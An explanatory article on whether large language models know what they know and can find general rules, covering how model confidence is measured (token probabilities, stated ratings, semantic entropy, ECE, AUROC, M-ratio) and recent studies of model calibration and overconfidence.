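# Metacognition and abstraction in AI models: whether they know what they know and can discover general rules

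## What are metacognition and abstraction, and what do they mean for an AI model?

Metacognition is assessing and regulating one's own thinking. A student uses it when she senses that she hasn't understood a chapter and reads it again. Abstraction is finding a general rule or concept in particular cases and applying it to new ones. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades, and researchers now look for them in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, its users must do all the checking. A model also needs to be able to find unfamiliar rules to be of much help with problems unlike those in its training.

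### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 92%, "Sydney" 4%, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The software around the model then samples one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes hundreds of these rounds. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers.

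The model is a neural network, made of stacked layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, normally stay fixed after training. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input, called activations, change with every new text. So if a model detects that it can't answer a question, the sign must be in the activations or in the text it has already written.

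The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model makes predictions on an immense body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after its mistakes. A language model mostly predicts the next token of existing text. Post-training then refines the model, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution.

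None of this includes a separate step in which the model checks whether its answer is true. The token probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue, which is different from how certain the model is of the answer. A model could have learned well that Canberra is Australia's capital and still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra".

### Chain of thought and inference-time computation

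A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token in it becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can build on intermediate results instead of answering immediately. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle and answers adapted from real AI responses. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and defended the choice by explaining that a white cube looks dark inside a cup of coffee. A reasoning model worked through the riddle's lines, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean as the best fit. Its text reads like a person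 weighing guesses, but this doesn't show whether a comparable process occurs in the model's activations. The report also notes that reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive chains.

Producing a chain of thought takes computing power while the model is answering. Computation used at this stage, rather than during training, is called inference-time computation, and there are two basic ways to use it.

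One is sequential, where the model extends a single line of reasoning and later steps depend on earlier ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a blunt way to force this. Whenever the model is about to end its thinking, the software suppresses the end marker and can append the word "Wait", so the model continues and may reconsider. A more deliberate version has the model criticise its finished answer and then revise it.

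The other approach is parallel. The model makes several independent attempts, and one is selected by majority vote, by running each candidate program on test cases, or by a model that reads all the candidates. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points to the weakness of this approach on hard problems. If the model is unlikely to solve a problem in any single attempt, the number of attempts needed for one success grows very fast, and progress stalls at any practical compute budget.

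Parallel attempts also need something that can recognise the right answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share of problems solved as the share on which at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the share of those on which the selection rule picks a right one. If some attempt succeeds on 90% of problems and the rule chooses correctly on 80% of those, the final score is 72%. One comparison applied different rules to the same candidates, which were three programs written by each of five models for each of 100 programming tasks. When each model judged its own programs, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct, compared with 453 when software picked the program that passed the most of the task's published examples. Poor judgement explains less of this gap than it might seem, because in many runs the judging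 stage returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

Yang and colleagues give revision a similar piece of bookkeeping. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d.$$

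Suppose revision corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and makes 10% of its right ones wrong. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains six percentage points. A model that starts at 80% loses two, since it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about which answers it revises, which requires telling right answers from wrong ones.

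An AI agent can't retry some tasks, such as sending an email or deleting a file, because the first attempt changes its surroundings. For these tasks, Yang and colleagues had models draft several plans, pick one, and carry out only that one.

Commercial products combine the different kinds of extra work. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 always has thinking turned on, and an "effort" setting controls its depth. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's guide to its programming tool, effort also controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user. A better result at high effort could therefore come from longer reasoning, more checking, or more information.

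### Metacognition in psychology

The experimental study of metacognition began with memory. In 1965 the psychologist Josef Hart showed that people who cannot recall something can still judge fairly reliably whether they will be able to remember it. John Flavell, a child psychologist, coined the word in the following decade by analogy with "metalanguage", language about language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on metacognition, Flavell saw it as knowledge about cognition, closely related to the ability to attribute thoughts to other people. A rival tradition started from feedback loops, in which a system compares its current state with a goal, acts on the difference, and compares again. On this view, metacognition requires regulation but not a theory of one's own mind.

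The framework that most later work borrows belongs to the second tradition. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which keeps a continually updated model of the object level. Two flows of information connect the levels, which Nelson and Narens compare to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Through monitoring, the listening side, the meta level receives information about how the work is going. Through control, the speaking side, it starts, continues, changes or stops the work. The two are logically independent, so a system might track its own errors closely without being able to act on them, or change course often without any information about how the work is going.

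For a language model, monitoring means judging its own knowledge, answers or progress, and control means acting on that judgement, for example by stopping, retrying, checking or declining to answer.

An experiment described by Nelson and Narens shows how a fault in monitoring can look like a fault in control. Researchers told students to study each item on a list until they were certain they would recall it on a coming test. The students decided for themselves when to stop, and then recalled 49% of the items. If they believed they had learned the items, stopping was sensible and their monitoring was wrong, though an observer might think they were lazy. Nelson and Narens suggest that one cause of such errors may be that people test themselves on an item while it is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to whether they will remember it later. Their preliminary results indicated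 that judgements improve after a short delay. They leave open how far motivation also affects study time.

Metacognitive judgements also differ in timing. A prospective judgement comes before the answer ("Will I be able to solve this?"), and a retrospective one comes after it ("Was that right?"). These are quite different tasks for a language model, because beforehand it has only the question to go on, while afterwards it also has its own chain of thought and its answer. Those may contain a visible mistake, or may fluently defend a wrong idea, as with the sugar cube. Nelson and Narens further distinguish prospective judgements of how easy something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot recall at the moment. They report that people's scores on these do not correlate highly, so success on one such test is weak evidence of success on another.

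Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope that a researcher examines to learn where its image is faithful and where it is distorted, instead of simply trusting the image as an early astronomer did. They treat a person's report of confidence as behaviour to compare with actual performance. The same approach works for a model that writes "I am not sure". The phrase alone is weak evidence that the model can tell what it knows, since the training text is full of people saying it. It becomes better evidence if the model writes it more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

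### A word without an agreed definition

Psychologists disagree about what counts as metacognition. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, observes that some researchers mean "knowing what one knows", while others mean any ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity. The underlying dispute is whether metacognition requires beliefs about one's own mind. Researchers who think it does dismiss the behaviour of animals and infants as simple learning from rewards. Their opponents point out that 20-month-old children turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, well before they can talk about their mental states. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the objection that unconscious self-regulation is everywhere, so this looser standard would count even keeping one's balance as metacognition.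 Defenders of the looser standard usually reply by limiting metacognition to activities whose goal is information, such as remembering or solving a problem.

AI researchers use the word even more loosely. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition and no consensus. Researchers often use the term for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Others use it for a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, for its belief that it knows a claim (true or not), or for changing strategy when the task changes. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) add further uses, including styles of prompting, the planning of document searches and the control of software tools.

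The "reflect and revise" usage is the most misleading of these, because a program that prompts a model to improve every answer will get a second draft every time, whether or not the model has judged the first. Ji and colleagues usefully define metacognition by its function, without requiring conscious introspection, and count monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available to guide evaluation or control. They consider repeated generation to be just resampling or rewriting if it does not update the system's estimate of what remains to be done.

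Some cases are hard to classify. Liu and colleagues describe a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, that improved decisions about when the model should use a tool. The information was inside the model, but the external probe had to extract it and act on it. A definition based on internal signals can credit the model with metacognition, but under Ji and colleagues' definition the credit seems to belong to the model and probe together, at least until the model uses the signal unaided.

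It is also unclear whether a model that behaves metacognitively has metacognition or only imitates people who do. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives a reason for doubt. Human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, a fresh evaluation of the internal state that produced the answer. Language models may form nothing similar unless prompted to. Liu and colleagues treat the debate as open and note that metacognition does not obviously require consciousness. Without settling this debate, experiments can make progress by testing whether a model's self-assessments match its performance and whether they draw on information that an outsider could not see.

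### Abstraction, and where the two abilities meet

Abstraction means working out a general rule from a few cases and applying it to a new one. Someone new to a town who sees buses arrive at 8:10, 8:30 and 8:50 might conclude that they run every twenty minutes and walk to the stop in time for the 9:10. A neighbour who has memorised the timetable would also arrive in time without working out any rule, so an observer at the stop couldn't tell which of them had used abstraction. Tests of language models have the same problem. The models are trained on so much text that a right answer may reflect a familiar pattern instead of a newly found rule.

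Engineers also use "abstract" in a second sense, to describe features that a neural network learns. In an image model, for instance, early layers may detect edges and deeper layers may combine them into faces. The network learns these features by training on huge numbers of examples. Working out an unfamiliar rule from three examples, while answering, is a different ability, even if it depends on features the network has already learned.

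Suppose the 9:10 comes but the 9:30 does not. The newcomer's rule fitted every earlier observation, but so did others, such as "every twenty minutes until the end of the rush hour". The newcomer has to notice that the missing bus counts against the rule, which is monitoring, and then decide whether to assume the bus is late, look for a better rule, or ask someone, which is control. Anyone looking for a hidden rule needs both, because the first guess is often wrong and no one points out the error. A solver with plenty of ideas but poor monitoring will hold on to a bad rule and explain away the exceptions. Even a solver with good monitoring, who knows that a rule has failed, still has to find a better one.

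Several questions about current models follow from this, and they need separate evidence:

- Does a model's confidence rise and fall with the correctness of its answers, and does it draw on anything beyond what an outsider could infer from the question?
- When a model has registered a problem, does it do anything about it?
- Given a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, does a model find the rule, or a shortcut that fits the examples and fails on the next case?
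- Does more inference-time computation improve a model's judgement of its answers, or only the answers?
- Does success at finding rules in puzzles carry over to science and mathematics, where nobody has promised that a simple rule exists?

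## How is a model's knowledge of itself measured?

To test whether a model is more confident when its answers are right, researchers need a confidence score for each answer, a record of which answers were right, and a formula for comparing the two. How they choose to do each of these affects the result, and the same model can score very well on one measure and very poorly on another.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

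The most direct source is the set of probabilities from which the model samples its tokens. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. An answer in free text usually has several tokens, whose probabilities must somehow become one number. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes the mean of their logarithms,

$$\frac{\log q_1+\log q_2+\dots+\log q_n}{n},$$

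where $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's $n$ tokens as it wrote them. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is −0.51, which is equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per token. Unlike a sum, the mean does not penalise an answer just for being long. Cacioli describes it as a measure of fluency, because a fluent wrong answer also scores high. Outsiders can't use it at all on commercial models whose makers keep the token probabilities to themselves.

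A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, and an ordinary user could see the reply. But the model generates its answer token by token, like the rest of its text, so habits of wording can affect the number.

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives the same answer. If seven of ten attempts to name Australia's capital produce "Canberra", the model's output consistency is 70%, which can serve as its confidence. Steyvers and Peters point out a similar theory in psychology that people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time.

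Counting identical answers also goes wrong when a model words one answer in several ways. Suppose ten attempts produce "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "the city of Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. The most common wording has a share of only 40%, although nine of the ten answers agree. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

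$$H=-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Zero means that every answer had the same meaning, and higher values mean less confidence. With the four wordings as separate groups, the entropy is 1.85 bits. With one group for Canberra and one for Sydney, it is 0.47. The method depends on reliable judgements about which answers mean the same, which are easy for capital cities and much harder for paragraphs.

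A researcher can also show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. This method, called P(True), calculates confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" as the next token. If "true" has a probability of 0.72 and "false" 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80%. Because the model evaluates only the answer it gave, the probability is no longer split among different wordings of that answer.

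These methods can disagree, so a claim about a model's confidence is incomplete without the method used to measure it. Researchers can compare a stated confidence of 80% directly with the share of answers that are right. Semantic entropy values, such as 0.47 bits, can only be used to rank answers from more to less certain, unless someone first works out what share of answers is right at each level of entropy.

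### Calibration and telling answers apart

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A researcher sorts $N$ answers into $B$ bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence.

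The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Low values are better for both. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

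$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr).$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% for its six right answers and 70% for its four wrong ones.

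| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 60% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.34 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because its confidence equals its accuracy. For model B, the six right answers have a gap of 0.1 and the four wrong ones a gap of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. A user who relied on ECE would choose model A, which is the wrong choice because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With model B, a user who accepts only answers above 80% confidence gets all six right answers and no wrong ones.

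Model B's fault is also easier to repair. A table that converts 90% to 100% and 70% to 0% would bring its ECE on these questions to zero. No such table helps model A, because it always gives the same number. In practice, someone has to build the table from answers already checked, and it may not work for other questions.

The Brier score combines the two qualities, which is why the models' scores are fairly close. It equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends on how often the model is right. That last term is 0.24 for both models. Model A has no penalty and no credit. Model B has a penalty of 0.202 and a credit of 0.24, which cancels the last term.

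ECE can also improve when a model gets no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. If a model gives every answer 90% confidence, its ECE falls from 0.10 to zero when its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers 81% confidence and is right on 71% of them, and gives the other half 89% confidence and is right on 99%. With a single bin from 80% to 90%, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel and the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, it is 0.10.

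Which quality matters more depends on the use. Someone who sees a single "80%" beside a diagnosis needs such diagnoses to be right about 80% of the time. A system that keeps the more certain half of a model's answers and sends the rest to a person mainly needs the model's confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. Cacioli tested this kind of selection on four small open models from 2024, using token probabilities to measure confidence. For the base version of Llama 3 (trained to continue text but not to follow instructions), accuracy rose from 47.8% on all answers to 74.0% on the more certain half. For Gemma 2, it rose from 62.7% to 80.1%. Gemma 2 gained less because its confidence was less informative, but its accuracy on that half was still higher.

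### Separating self-knowledge from skill

AUROC also has a weakness, because a model's skill at the task affects its score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed over decades of experiments on perception, explains why and offers a correction.

Take a model that has to say whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, $x$. Positive sentences tend to produce higher values than negative ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The model answers "positive" whenever $x$ is above a cutoff. Its skill, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. A researcher can estimate it from the answers alone:

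$$d'=z(\mathrm{HR})-z(\mathrm{FAR}).$$

The hit rate (HR) is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, $d'$ is $z(0.84) - z(0.16)$, or about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model with rates of 98% and 50% also has a $d'$ of about 2. It separates the sentences equally well, but its low cutoff makes it label them positive too readily.

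An ideal observer, in this theory, bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer. The further $x$ lies from the cutoff, the surer it is. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that such an observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. The M-ratio compares the two:

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

Suppose the model with a $d'$ of 2 and a cutoff midway between the curves marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". If it used its evidence ideally and said "sure" whenever $x$ was more than one standard deviation from the cutoff, it would be sure of 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Suppose it is instead sure of 36% of its wrong answers, and still 59% of its right ones. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 would show that pattern, so meta-$d'$ is 1 and the M-ratio is 0.5, which means the model had better evidence than its confidence shows. The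 ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information between answering and rating its confidence, for example by checking its work.

The same theory shows how skill contaminates AUROC. The following values are for three ideal observers, all with the cutoff midway between the curves:

| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 1 |

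All three make full use of their evidence, yet AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90. When the curves are far apart, most correct answers fall far from the cutoff, while mistakes tend to fall just past it and so get low confidence. A higher AUROC may therefore mean only that a model is better at the task.

### Does the correction change the ranking?

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) compared the two measures on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so on every task, every model rated its confidence without using all of its evidence.

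GPT-5's AUROC varied largely with the difficulty of the task. It was 0.87 on positive and negative sentences, 0.73 on speech and writing, and 0.77 on deleted words. Its M-ratios, which correct for difficulty, were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83, with no significant difference between them. AUROC alone would therefore suggest that its self-knowledge varied more than the M-ratios indicate.

In one comparison, DeepSeek's model, tested on positive and negative sentences, had a higher AUROC than Mistral's, tested on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this comparison to illustrate the problem, and it changes both the model and the task. When the models did the same task, the one with the higher AUROC usually had the higher M-ratio too. AUROC may therefore be adequate for choosing a model for one task, but comparisons across tasks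 need M-ratio's correction.

Cacioli at first reported that the ranking of models answering the same questions reversed completely between the two measures. The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* covered 224,000 answers that the four small models gave to factual questions. Mistral had the highest AUROC (0.86) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85). Gemma 2 had the lowest AUROC (0.75) and tied for the highest M-ratio (1.05). If these figures were right, a buyer comparing the models by AUROC would choose Mistral, while one comparing them by M-ratio would rank it last.

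Cacioli has since withdrawn both the M-ratios and the reversal. An open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" does not offer two fixed alternatives, so it produces no hits and false alarms for computing $d'$. The first version instead computed $d'$ from how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, and computed meta-$d'$ from the same probabilities. The ratio therefore compared a signal with itself and was bound to be near 1, so the differences between 0.85 and 1.05 mean little.

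The current version replaces the M-ratio with a measure of how much knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is correct, as a fraction of the original uncertainty. In the earlier ten-question example, model A would score 0 and model B would score 1. On Cacioli's data, this measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did.

Liu and colleagues still cite the withdrawn finding of a reversal in their July 2026 survey. To show how much the method of obtaining confidence matters, they also compare M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 from stated confidence. This comparison is unsound. The higher range matches Cacioli's withdrawn values, although Liu and colleagues credit it to a different study. Those values came from small models answering open trivia questions, while the lower range comes from mostly much larger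 models and other tests.

### How the scale affects stated confidence

That lower range comes from *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which investigated the scale on which models state their confidence. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those answers.

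This clustering leaves most ECE bins nearly empty, and a small shift in the bin boundaries can move a large share of the answers from one bin to another. The clustering also makes AUROC less informative, because two answers that both received 95 can't be ranked.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. A range of 0 to 20 gave a higher M-ratio than 0 to 100 for every model, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The coarsest scale, 0 to 5, gave worse results than 0 to 20. The advantage of 0 to 20 remained when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2 and when they made the sampling more random for the two models. A scale from 60 to 100 gave worse results because the models' replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, most replies were still multiples of five, and up to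 21% of a model's replies were clearly outside the permitted range.

A person who always said "95" would seem not to be thinking about the question, and the models' confidence scores raise the same suspicion. The scores were still informative, with average AUROCs ranging from 0.74 to 0.88. But a preference for round numbers may explain part of what looks like a model's poor self-knowledge.

The exact M-ratios deserve some caution because Dai and Wang also compute $d'$ from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection to comparing a signal with itself seems to apply to them too. The comparison between scales is more reliable because meta-$d'$ itself rose at 0–20 while accuracy stayed about the same. However, the method divides ratings into high and low at a fixed point, 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale. At a cut of 0.9, 90 out of 100 counts as low and 91 as high, so some of the gain could depend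 on where the numbers a model uses most often fall relative to the cut. The advice to try a 0–20 scale is easy to follow, but the experiment covers three sets of questions and does not establish why the scale works.

### Open-ended answers, rare errors and shared difficulty

These methods are weakest on open-ended answers, which make up most of what people ask chatbots for. A researcher can label each answer right or wrong and treat the task as having two choices, but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may break the assumptions behind meta-$d'$. AUROC and ECE still work with these labels, but long answers are a problem for them too. If a model writes a page about a medicine and gets the dose wrong, one label and one confidence score for the whole page cannot show whether the model was unsure about the dose.

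Even short answers are hard to grade at scale. Cacioli's original automatic grader compared each reply with a list of accepted answers and tended to reject right answers that came with extra words, so it underrated the most verbose model. An intermediate version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, but most of that pattern disappeared with a better grader. When people checked a further 630 replies, they found that 18.4% of those the better grader had rejected were right. Grading errors affect every measure in this section, because a model that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the grader marks that answer wrong.

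It is also hard to measure how well a model recognises its errors when it makes very few. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right, there are only ten errors to test it on. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) encountered this problem with diagnostic questions.

The study relies mainly on AUROC. Its M-ratios are only exploratory because the dataset was small, accuracy was near the ceiling in some cases and the confidence ratings covered a narrow range. Servajean and Servajean needed 10,000 to 20,000 sentences for each estimate. According to recent psychology research they cite, the M-ratio is less independent of skill than intended, though it remains a reasonable default for two-choice tasks.

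A high score may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could earn a good AUROC by recognising obscure questions that are hard for everyone, without knowing anything particular about itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests this with yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks. If models know their own strengths, the more confident of two models should tend to do better on a question. But the link between confidence and performance collapsed once the analysis left out the questions on which all the models agreed. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before stating their confidence. Confidence based on general difficulty can still warn a user about a risky answer, though it is much less help in deciding which of several models to ask.

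### Measuring choices instead of ratings

In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google DeepMind also named metacognition as one of five abilities with the largest gap in evaluation, along with learning, attention, executive functions (such as planning and switching between tasks) and social cognition. The five come from a list of ten abilities that the company expects to matter for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. DeepMind proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, and then locating each system within the range of human scores. In March 2026 it opened a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities.

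In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one entrant, zxsimon, doubts that a model's stated confidence means much, since the model may not act on it, and suggests inferring confidence from bets instead. If a right answer wins one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The model's choice therefore shows whether its confidence is above or below that threshold, assuming it picks the option with the higher expected score regardless of risk. zxsimon and a partner entered tests of both metacognition and executive functions, and won a prize for the latter with Turn Bench, which uses simple games in which the conditions change partway through and the player has to switch strategy.

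The contest also prompted part of a larger test, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas. In five of the areas, the model had to choose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points, and one that keeps every answer scores zero.

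A score of zero is ambiguous, because the model may have failed to notice its errors or may have noticed them and done nothing. The score is also unreliable when a model makes few errors. GLM-5, the most accurate model in Cacioli's ranking, got only one of the 88 questions on executive functions wrong, so that one answer determines its withdrawal rate for wrong answers in one of the five areas averaged into its score. DeepSeek R1 made no errors in four areas, so the score cannot be computed for them, and it withdrew more than 90% of its answers anyway. Cacioli left it out of the rankings.

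The sixth area, which Cacioli developed for the contest, tests a model's judgement before it answers. The model can answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to regulate their behaviour. But a hint earns at most half credit, so answering directly is better whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A model that knew exactly how uncertain it was could have made nearly the same choices.

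## Do current models know what they know?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that when multiple-choice questions were suitably formatted, the token probabilities large models gave their answers roughly matched how often those answers were right. With extra training, the models could also predict whether they could answer a question, though these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

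Today's chatbots go through far more post-training, and they usually express confidence to users in words or numbers. In more recent experiments, researchers therefore ask models to rate their confidence as a number, count how often they say they don't know, or observe what they choose to do.

### Confidence changes too little with difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Four were ordinary tests: true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading questions from the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the law-school equivalent). In the fifth, the researchers supplied an answer, told the model the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. In the sixth, LifeEval, the model guessed the age at which an American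 of a given sex, who had already reached a given age, would die, and gave the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

Overall, the models reported 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time. The table averages the study's figures over five reasoning models and six others, which Michael and colleagues call chat models. The overall figures are not simple averages of the table's rows.

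| Question set | Reasoning: right | Reasoning: confidence | Reasoning: ECE | Chat: right | Chat: confidence | Chat: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 85% | 93% | 0.10 | 80% | 92% | 0.12 |
| Science | 97% | 91% | 0.06 | 95% | 91% | 0.07 |
| Reading | 97% | 84% | 0.14 | 92% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Logic puzzles | 75% | 86% | 0.19 | 45% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Supplied answers | 52% | 66% | 0.15 | 52% | 71% | 0.20 |
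| Age at death | 54% | 54% | 0.04 | 53% | 66% | 0.15 |

On the easy science and reading questions, nearly every model was underconfident. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the reading questions right with an average confidence of 76%. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 36% right with 86% confidence. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The nine points of overall overconfidence therefore depend on the mix of questions, and the same models would appear underconfident on a test made up of reading questions.

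The reasoning models' advantage is also uneven. It is large on the logic puzzles, but on trivia, science and reading their expected calibration error is almost the same as the chat models'. The study's labels follow the companies' marketing and sort the models imperfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a chat model, got 97% of the puzzles right with 97% confidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, both labeled reasoning models, got fewer than half right with 81% and 71% confidence. Most of the gap on the puzzles seems to come from which models could solve them. The puzzle results also cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

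LifeEval separates confidence from skill better. If a model guesses age $\hat y$ for someone who has already reached a certain age, the true chance that the guess is within $r$ years is

$$p=\sum_{i=\hat y-r}^{\hat y+r} S_i\,q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Both come from official American life tables. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. Their guesses were almost equally good, yet their average confidence ranged from 50% to 80%.

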